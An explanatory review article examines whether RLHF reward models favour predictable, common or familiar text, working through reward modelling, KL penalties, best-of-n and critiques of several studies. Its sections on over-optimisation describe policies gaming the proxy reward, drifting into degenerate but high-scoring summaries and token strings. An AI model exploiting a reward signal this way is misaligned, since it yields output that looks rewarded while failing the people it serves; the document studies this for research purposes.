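# Do learned reward models favour typical, familiar or fluent outputs, and how does this drive over-optimisation?

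## What are reward models, reference models and over-optimisation?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a human rater would like the response. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT and many chatbots since. Most people can say which of two answers to an open-ended question they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. RLHF trains the reward model on many such choices, then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

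A reward model's score is only an estimate of how good a response is, and training strongly optimises the language model for that score. If reward models rate predictable or generic text slightly too highly, a language model trained against them could become bland. But the errors could just as well be of another kind. Reward models might overrate long responses or certain strings of nonsense, and the same training would then favour those instead. Telling these cases apart takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

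### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In this last step the language model is called the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

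*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and unusually well-documented case from OpenAI. The researchers wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which language models process text). They showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of more than 64,000 such comparisons. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Roughly a quarter of these judgements would therefore change with a different judge, so no reward model can be much more certain than that about what people prefer.

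To build the reward model, the team took a language model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries and added a small layer that outputs one number. This is still the usual design. A reward model therefore starts training with whatever the language model had learned about which text is probable.

The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model says that

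P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the score gap is 1, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%, since exp(−1) is about 0.37. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Predictions depend only on gaps, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

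Training then adjusts the network to lower its average loss. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so if longer or more predictably worded responses win more often in the data, giving points for those features lowers the loss.

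Developers no longer always train a scalar model of this kind. Lambert describes prompting a general-purpose language model to act as a judge, with instructions, a question and two candidate answers. Other developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have a model mark each criterion as met or not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the share of the total weight that a response earns, and a response earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. If two virtues are worth 5 and 3 and one fault is worth −2, a response that shows only the first virtue and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. *Open Rubric System* (2026) replaces the trained scalar model with an off-the-shelf judge guided by a written set of principles, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges during training and makes their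 disagreement part of the signal. All of these methods still give the optimiser something to maximise, and a judge, like a reward model, is built on a language model, so the worry about predictable text applies to them too.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and KL divergence

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear. This product shrinks very fast as the text gets longer, so people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the product is 0.02 and the log-likelihood is −3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

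A six-token response in which every token has probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −4.2, so as a whole text it is less likely than the short response. But its average log-likelihood per token is higher, at −0.7 compared with −1.3. From here on, typicality means this per-token average under a stated model. Whole-text likelihood falls with nearly every added word, so using it to study reward models would confuse predictability with length, itself a known source of error.

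Perplexity expresses the same average as exp(−average), which is 3.7 for the short response and 2 for the long one. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it faced two equally likely tokens at each step. Psycholinguists prefer surprisal, the negative log-probability of a single word in its context.

These quantities describe one text under one model. KL divergence compares two models. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's, where the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives each 50%, and after training the policy gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is

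0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Identical distributions would give 0. Researchers often call KL a "distance", but it is not strictly one, because swapping the two models changes the result to 0.51 in this example. Real prompts have too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate KL by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference in log-likelihood between the two models.

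### Two ways to optimise against a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score. They subtracted a penalty for leaving the reference model:

total reward = score − β × (policy log-likelihood − reference log-likelihood).

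If a response scores 2.0, has a log-likelihood of −20 under the policy and −25 under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the total is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a closed form for the policy that maximises this objective.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. It draws n responses from the unchanged model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses still follow a different distribution from ordinary samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between the two as ln(n) − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n can therefore favour some of the responses the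 model already produces, but it cannot move far from the model's original distribution, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit built in.

### What "typical" can mean

The claim that reward models favour typical text can mean several things, because researchers measure at least four properties that "typical" might describe: how predictable the text is to a base model, how familiar it is to one particular model, how common its vocabulary is, and how easy it is for people to read.

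A text's predictability is its per-token log-likelihood under a base model, which is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet tuned to be an assistant. Researchers test for a bias towards predictable text by checking whether log-likelihood still predicts preferences when quality is held fixed.

A cliché is predictable to every language model, so a high likelihood under one model is weak evidence that a response matches that model's own style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a response's familiarity to a model as its log-likelihood under that model minus the median log-likelihood under a panel of other models. It divides each log-likelihood by the response's length in bytes instead of tokens, because different models tokenise text differently. For example, if a response averages −0.60 nats per byte under one model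 and the median for the others is −0.75, its familiarity to that model is +0.15. A cliché that averages −0.20 under every model is much more predictable, but its familiarity is zero.

Common vocabulary means words that occur often, whatever the context. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models overvalue tokens that are frequent in this sense. Frequency and predictability overlap considerably, but they are not interchangeable. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) examined both in Spanish. For 225 nouns, the frequency of a word in speech to children strongly predicted the age at which children learn it (a correlation of −0.59), while surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is in context, explained nothing reliable beyond frequency and word length. In adults' eye movements, however, higher surprisal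 from one of the language models predicted longer looks at a word after controlling for frequency and length.

Fluency is how easy a text is for a person to read. Likelihood is a decent proxy for it. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) checked readability measures against eye-tracking data and found that surprisal, which is higher for less likely words, tended to do best. The proxy is known to fail on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong parse and then force a restart. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) reviews work on these sentences, where language models' surprisal diverges from human reading times.

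Three sentences show that common wording, ease of reading and predictability can occur separately. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is the textbook garden-path sentence. Every word is common, but most people need several attempts to read it. "The mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the cell" contains a rare word, yet any language model, or anyone who has taken a biology class, could complete it. "My aunt keeps seven goats on the roof" is easy to read and uses everyday words, but few models would have predicted the goats. None of the three illustrates familiarity, because none is likely to be much more predictable to one large model than to the rest. A paragraph in a particular chatbot's house style would be a better example.

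So we can't assume that a result about one property holds for another without further evidence. A reward model that overvalues frequent words might not favour predictable sentences, and one that scores a certain chatbot's style highly might do so because that chatbot wrote many of the winning answers in its training data. Outsiders can run these tests only on reward models they can download. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that few had been public, and the ones that leading companies use internally mostly remain unavailable.

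### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy approximates, ideally the considered judgement of the people who will use the model. Over-optimisation happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

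Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The gold score first rose and later fell. Much of what researchers know about over-optimisation comes from set-ups like this one, which can reveal errors that the proxies add but not biases that they inherit from the gold model. In this experiment, the gold model had itself learned from human comparisons and shared the GPT-3 architecture with its proxies. If it gives undue credit to predictable text, that credit is measured as quality.

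A policy under this kind of pressure can settle on the few most expected answers and drop the rest, which is called mode collapse. It might, for example, tell the same joke every time it is asked for one. The policy can also drift into odd text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are close to arbitrary and some are very high. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty both to discourage collapse onto a single mode and to keep the policy near the kind of summaries the reward model had trained on.

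The KL penalty is much better at keeping a policy from drifting into strange outputs than at preserving its variety. If the reference model gives a certain answer half the time and the policy always gives it, the policy has lost all its variety, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy instead spends half its responses on a string to which the reference model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is about 6.2 nats.

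Stiennon and colleagues printed summaries from a policy that they had deliberately over-optimised, to a KL divergence of about 250. (Best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10 to the power of 109 samples to get there.) For a post by a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Any base model would rate this as atypical English. Yet the other summaries in the set are very similar. An employee, a landlord and a jobless "kid" all "stubbornly postponees" something too, and many of the summaries end by begging for help, often with "pls halp". The policy had drifted into strange text and also become repetitive. Sameness in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that its reward model favours expected text. Better evidence would come from checking what the outputs have converged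 on and how probable that text is under the reference model.

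## Do human raters prefer text that is more predictable?

Reward models learn from people's choices, so one that overrates predictable text may have learned to do so from its raters. Psychology gives some reason to expect people to favour predictable text, and the human ratings in at least one large dataset are consistent with this. But predictable text is often better, so raters who judged only quality would produce the same pattern.

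### Familiarity and liking

The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if those encounters weren't rewarding. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named it in 1968. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* explains that part of his evidence came from comparing how often words occur with how favourably people rate them. People rate common words more favourably, but this could be because they come to like what they hear often, or because they talk more about things they like. Later experiments avoided this ambiguity by controlling how often each participant saw a given drawing or nonsense word.

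Processing fluency is the explanation most relevant to written text. Familiar things take less effort to process, which feels pleasant, and people attribute that pleasure to the things themselves. A sentence can benefit from this effect even on first reading if it resembles many others the reader has seen. Other explanations, such as an initial wariness of new things that fades when nothing bad happens, apply less obviously to a chatbot's answers.

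In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to preference data. They hypothesise that annotators systematically favour conventional text. They also draw on the availability heuristic (people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) and schema congruity theory, which they cite for the claim that people scrutinise information less when it fits what they already believe. They add that people tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process.

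However, the psychology research doesn't support a preference that keeps growing with familiarity. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves, which Simply Psychology also describes, found an inverted U, with liking rising fastest over the first few exposures, then levelling off and eventually falling. The shape held for images but not for sounds. In Meyers-Levy and Tybout's 1989 experiments on schema congruity, which Zhang and colleagues cite, people likewise preferred new products that differed moderately from their category to both ordinary and very odd ones. The exposure effect sometimes doesn't appear. The Psychologist reports a study of face judgements that didn't find it, perhaps because participants were reluctant to say they disliked someone based on their face.

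So it is plausible that raters like fairly predictable text, but there is little reason to expect them to like the most predictable text best. None of these experiments used paragraphs of chatbot prose, so answering the question requires data on how people rate that kind of text.

### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as an equation:

reward = true quality + α × (log-likelihood under a base model) + noise.

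If α is positive, the more likely of two equally good responses gets the higher reward. Estimating α requires a measure of quality that is separate from the raters' overall preference. HelpSteer, a public dataset, comes close to providing one because its annotators rated each response's correctness and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as a proxy for true quality and helpfulness as a proxy for the reward.

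Researchers collected 6,874 pairs of responses, where the two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each response's average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses the difference in those averages to predict which response has the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on the difference was 0.57 under Llama and 0.65 under GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The more predictable response therefore tended to be rated more helpful, and chance is unlikely to explain the result.

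With a weight of 0.57, a response that averages 1 nat per token more than its rival has odds of exp(0.57), or 1.77, to 1 of winning, which is a 64% chance. Few pairs differ by that much. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.42 for a difference of one standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats per token. A response wins about 59% of the time when it is one standard deviation more typical than its rival, and about 41% when it is one standard deviation less typical. The paper's main result is the gap between these two win rates, which is 17 percentage points under Llama and 19 under GLM.

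That compares two fairly extreme cases. If the differences follow a bell curve, the gap in an average pair is about 0.5 nats per token, and raters prefer the more typical response about 57% of the time.

A second version of the regression uses 28,283 pairs and adds the difference in correctness as a predictor. The weights fall slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the swing in win probability grows to between 28 and 29 points because the standard deviation of the likelihood gap is about twice as large in the full set, at roughly 1.3 nats per token. Pairs whose correctness differs must therefore tend to have much larger gaps in likelihood. This would make sense if bad answers are often improbable too, and it suggests that likelihood carries information about quality.

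Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons (Stiennon et al.), HelpSteer-v2, UltraFeedback and Skywork Preference. Most of these have no separate correctness rating, so the team counted how often the preferred response was the one the base model rated more likely, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, and it tended to be higher for larger base models.

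*Verbalized Sampling* concludes from this evidence that typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse, and proposes a prompting method to recover the lost variety. The version at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference still calls the bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver". The argument relies on a formula in which a positive α sharpens the trained policy towards answers that are most likely under the reference model. But α in that formula multiplies the log-likelihood of the whole text, whereas the regression used log-likelihood per token, so its estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula.

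### What else could explain the result?

The main weakness is that equally correct answers can differ in quality. The regression predicts which response has the higher helpfulness rating, so whenever the ratings differ, something other than correctness separates the two responses. For example, two accurate answers might explain how to boil an egg, one in clear steps and the other in garbled English. The garbled answer is less helpful and also less probable, so its lower rating would count as evidence of typicality bias. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence, complexity and verbosity. Adding those ratings to the regression would have been an easy way to test this objection, but the published version controls only for correctness.

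The correctness ratings are themselves human judgements, and style may affect them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that annotators are more likely to believe a confident statement, and that complex language can make a writer seem knowledgeable and the content therefore true. If raters give easy, conventional prose too much credit for correctness, a typical response is less accurate than a rival with the same correctness rating, and the regression understates the raters' bias towards typical text. If they instead give complicated prose too much credit, the regression overstates that bias.

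Length is the most obvious confounder, and averaging per token doesn't fully remove it. Whole-text likelihood strongly favours shorter texts. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a simulated annotator that chose by likelihood picked the shorter text about 97% of the time. Dividing by the number of tokens can introduce the opposite error. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) measured reasoning text from four language models and found that the average log-probability per token rises with response length.

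One reason is that the opening words of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) saw this effect in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they scored short stories without giving the scoring model the prompt. One model had answered with the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, several times the average for a full story. They fixed the problem by putting the prompt before each story. Zhang and colleagues also conditioned their likelihoods on the prompt, which should remove part of the effect, but later sentences still have more context than earlier ones.

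If longer responses look more typical and raters prefer longer responses, a regression that omits length will overstate the effect of typicality. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 60% of the time, and 66% on prompts where users care more about length. The 60% figure is about as large as the HelpSteer effect of 59%.

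By a rough calculation, length could explain about a third of the typicality effect. A 60% win rate is 0.41 in log-odds, and the typicality effect under Llama is 0.35 per standard deviation. Suppose length also has an effect of 0.41 in HelpSteer, and that differences in length and in typicality have a correlation of 0.3. Length would then account for 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.12 of the 0.35, and the 17-point swing would shrink to 11. To explain the whole effect, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.9, which seems too high. The 0.3 is an assumption, but anyone with the dataset could easily measure the actual correlation.

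Controlling for length is difficult because longer answers are often more complete. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, and human judges preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse the length difference and asked returning annotators to judge again, but they still could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

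Only two of the datasets in the four-dataset check, the Reddit summaries and HelpSteer-v2, provide evidence purely about people. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference mixes human and machine labels. A language model might favour likely text for reasons unrelated to mere exposure.

### An independent check

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already made similar counts for a different purpose, to find out whether language models assign higher likelihood to the responses people prefer. They tested up to 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The table gives the range across their seven base models for the datasets built from human choices.

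| Dataset | Preferred response likelier per token | Preferred response likelier as a whole text |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| HH-RLHF, training split | 52.7–54.4% | 46.3–46.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation split | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training split | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |

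HH-RLHF records crowdworkers' choices between responses from Anthropic's assistants, and AlpacaFarm's validation set has several human votes per pair of responses. In both datasets, raters show a small preference for responses with higher per-token likelihood. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so most of these preference rates are hard to distinguish from 50%.

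Stanford Human Preferences uses Reddit comments, and treats a comment as preferred if it got more upvotes than its rival despite being posted later. The preferred comment was usually the more likely one in the training split but the less likely one in the test split. The two splits' averages differ by 14 points, far more than chance would produce with samples of this size. The direction of the effect can evidently depend on which posts are in the sample.

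Every figure in the right-hand column is below 50%, as we would expect if people tend to prefer longer responses. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the likelihoods in their four-dataset check were per token or for whole texts. If they used whole texts, their positive result is even more surprising given Chen and colleagues' figures.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that individual features of the responses in HH-RLHF, including length, have only weak effects on preference by themselves. The typicality effect also nearly vanishes in this dataset, which is consistent with length producing part of the effect elsewhere. This isn't proof, because HH-RLHF also differs from HelpSteer in its models, prompts and raters, and its noisy labels would weaken any association.

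These counts make it hard to call the pattern pervasive, but they don't refute the HelpSteer result, because they don't hold quality fixed either. If better answers tend to be less predictable, that could cancel out a real bias towards typical text.

### Is likelier text simply better?

Researchers have studied this question for longer in text generation than in reward modelling. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) selected continuations across a wide range of likelihoods and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate their quality on a five-point scale. Average quality rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline they named the "likelihood trap".

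In one example, the prompt was the start of a sentence about phone menus. The least likely continuation (log-likelihood −229) broke down into fragments such as "llallushoss@rahpx". A continuation at −86 was ordinary English, and the most likely one, at −23, repeated the prompt almost word for word.

In that paper's main experiment, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote continuations of 30 tokens each. At that length, a log-likelihood of −58 averages −1.9 per token, a perplexity of about 7. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's own samples had a higher likelihood. So for nearly everything the model would normally write, crowdworkers rated more likely text as better, and someone who measured only ordinary samples would find a positive association with no bias involved.

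Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the peak. Text with too much information per word is hard to follow, and text with too little is dull, so people should rate text highest when its information per word (surprisal) is close to the average for natural language. They generated stories and news summaries with seven kinds of decoding, the procedure for choosing each next token. Some of these search for high-probability text. Five annotators rated each example, over 3,000 in all.

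Well-rated stories clustered around the model's average surprisal, while poorly rated ones were mostly much too predictable. The trend remained after dividing by length. Excessive predictability was therefore the more common fault in this study, though it was rare in ordinary GPT-2 samples. The difference probably comes from the decoding, since methods that search for the most probable text produce a lot of text that is more predictable than the level at which ratings peak.

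Where a modern assistant's responses fall on this curve is less clear. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training lowered the per-token surprisal of two model families' stories by 7 to 25%, as measured by a base model from the other family, so today's responses may sit closer to the peak than GPT-2's did. They warn that "predictability is not quality in either direction". If responses lie on both sides of the peak, a linear regression like the one on HelpSteer averages the rise and the fall into a single weight that could describe neither. Plotting win rate across several bands of likelihood would show whether raters' preference rises and then falls.

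Predictability and quality can be positively correlated across single texts but negatively correlated across collections of texts. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, scored 50,000 responses from a Llama 2 model after RLHF. Across single responses, reward and log-likelihood under the original model had a rank correlation of 0.38. Across large collections generated with different sampling settings, average reward and average log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93. They show that this negative correlation follows mathematically from the way RLHF reweights the original model, whatever the relationship among single texts. The study measured quality with a reward model, not human ratings, so it isn't direct evidence of what raters prefer. But it does mean that comparing the average outputs of two systems can't show which of two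 responses people prefer.

The theory behind typicality bias makes its clearest prediction for open-ended requests, where many answers are about equally good and predictability could decide between them. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements on such requests, with 25 people judging each example. They found that several automatic scores, including perplexity, matched the ratings less well on responses of similar quality that divided the raters. If close calls were decided mainly by a shared preference for predictable text, likelihood should still predict the ratings well there. The drop is weak evidence against the theory, though, because any score will look worse when the average ratings are nearly equal.

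### How much of the effect is bias?

The 17 to 19 points in HelpSteer probably overestimate typicality bias, strictly defined as a preference for typical text when true quality is equal. A plausible adjustment for length lowers the 17 to about 11, and adjusting for clarity and completeness would presumably lower it further. In HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, the raw association is a few points at most. However, if raters give fluent text undeserved credit for correctness, the regression would miss some of the bias. The evidence is consistent with a true bias of several points or one close to zero, and it doesn't rule out a bias above 10 points in particular datasets.

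A direct experiment would give raters two answers with the same content, length and clarity, one worded more predictably than the other. Such pairs are hard to make. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to generate less predictable stories of equal quality to test machine judges, too many of the stories were broken for a clean comparison.

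## Do trained reward models score common words and familiar styles higher?

A reward model could learn to favour familiar text from its preference data, if raters tended to choose predictable responses or if one chatbot wrote many of the winning ones. It could also inherit this bias from the pretrained language model it is built from. Better raters might remove a bias that comes from the preference data, but they would do little about one inherited from the pretrained model.

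Researchers have found that reward models tend to score common words higher and their scores correlate weakly with how closely a response resembles certain chatbots' writing. These findings don't establish a typicality bias, because they don't come from comparing responses of equal quality.

### Common words

Christian and colleagues used one-word answers because there are few enough to test them all. They took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models and all with good results on the public benchmark RewardBench. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models had about 256,000 tokens to score and the Llama-based ones about 128,000. They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

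More frequent English words tended to get higher scores. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones and make better answers to "What is the best thing ever?", so the researchers reran the regression with each word's sentiment as a second predictor. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive frequency effect.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
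|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain much of the effect on the two positive prompts. On the "worst" prompt, negative words are the better answers but are rarer, so sentiment would hide some of a real frequency effect. The eight models in the bottom row are therefore the best evidence that frequency itself matters. The drop from ten to two may also be partly due to a smaller sample, since only words in a sentiment lexicon can enter the second regression. These are counts of significant results, so they don't measure how much reward a common word gains.

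Even the bottom row doesn't prove bias, because common words may be better answers. "War" is a more sensible reply to the "worst" prompt than the name of an obscure parasite, and a sentiment score wouldn't measure that difference.

The reward models' preference for common words has exceptions. One 2-billion-parameter model ranked "felicity" and "sonder" among its best answers to the "greatest" prompt, although the writer John Koenig only coined "sonder" in 2012. "Computer" ranked about 96th out of some 7,500 items on a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, but the reward models ranked it about 1,350th on average.

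One-word answers are also unlike the full chat responses that reward models learn from, and scores on such short items can depend heavily on how researchers present them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that when researchers added a suitable instruction to short ethics items, five reward models' scores on one set rose from 0.42–0.59 to 0.69–0.79. Some measures of stereotyping also changed sign. Christian and colleagues did prompt for a single word, which should make the problem less severe.

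The bigger limitation is that a common word can still be unlikely in a particular context. Christian and colleagues found that the first words to which fine-tuned language models assigned the highest probability after the same prompt were mostly words like "The" and "A", not the reward models' favourites. They also searched for longer high-scoring answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens. One result, for "What is the best thing ever?", ended with common words in an order hardly anyone would predict: "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

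### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues suspected that the frequency effect comes from pretraining. Their follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), didn't test this directly, but it did show that reward models inherit some biases from pretraining. It compared how the same ten reward models ranked "agency" words, which concern individual achievement (such as "freedom" and "success"), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

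Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On 27 negatively worded prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

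The team found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both after instruction tuning and before it. To compare two language models more systematically, they treated the difference between them as if it were a reward. The reasoning starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises that objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Running this backwards gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

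implicit reward = β × (log-probability under model 2 − log-probability under model 1) + a constant for the prompt.

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%. Llama's log-probability is higher by ln(4), or about 1.39, so training Gemma to imitate Llama would reward "Freedom".

The raw difference can be large even for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a scrap of computer code a one-in-a-trillion chance and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. That leaves 0.35 for "Freedom" in the example above and practically nothing for the scrap of code.

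For a real Gemma and a real Llama model, this measure ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

Differences in how developers trained the ten reward models could still explain these results. So the team trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, mostly removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third reward model, started from Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. Two reward models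 from other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

Reward models can inherit preferences that aren't in their preference data. We don't yet know whether a preference for common words is one of them. If it is, the frequency effect should be strongest early in reward-model training and fade as the model trains on more comparisons. The effect should grow instead if it comes from raters. The team published checkpoints from every 1,000 training steps, so anyone could test this by running the frequency regression on them.

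### Familiarity with particular models' styles

Fein and colleagues studied full-length responses. They took 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The 4,800 responses came from 24 language models. They scored each response with five reward models and computed its likelihood under ten other language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

The researchers measured each response's familiarity to each of the ten language models by taking its log-likelihood per byte under that model and subtracting the median under the other nine. For each of the 50 pairs of a reward model and a language model, they then calculated the rank correlation between familiarity and reward across all 4,800 responses. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to responses that are unusually predictable to that language model compared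 with the other nine.

The correlations were mostly weak, with an average absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Squaring a correlation roughly measures the share of variation in reward ranks that it accounts for, which is about 1% for these averages. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.37, and the largest accounts for about 14%. The table shows a selection.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | The reward model's own starting model | Lowest of the ten |
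|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.07 | not among the ten | −0.23 |

Inheriting a preference for the starting model's style adds very little to these correlations. For all five reward models, scores correlate most with familiarity to Qwen2.5-7B, which none of them started from, rather than with familiarity to their own starting model (fourth column). The three Skywork models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a training procedure but have different starting models. Familiarity to Llama 3.1 8B has a correlation of 0.19 with the scores of the reward model that started from it, and 0.17 with those of Skywork-Qwen-8B, which didn't. However, Fein and colleagues cite earlier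 work in which reward models ranked responses from their own lineage slightly higher.

The preference data is a more likely source. Fein and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses in widely used preference datasets, so reward models may have learned to recognise their styles.

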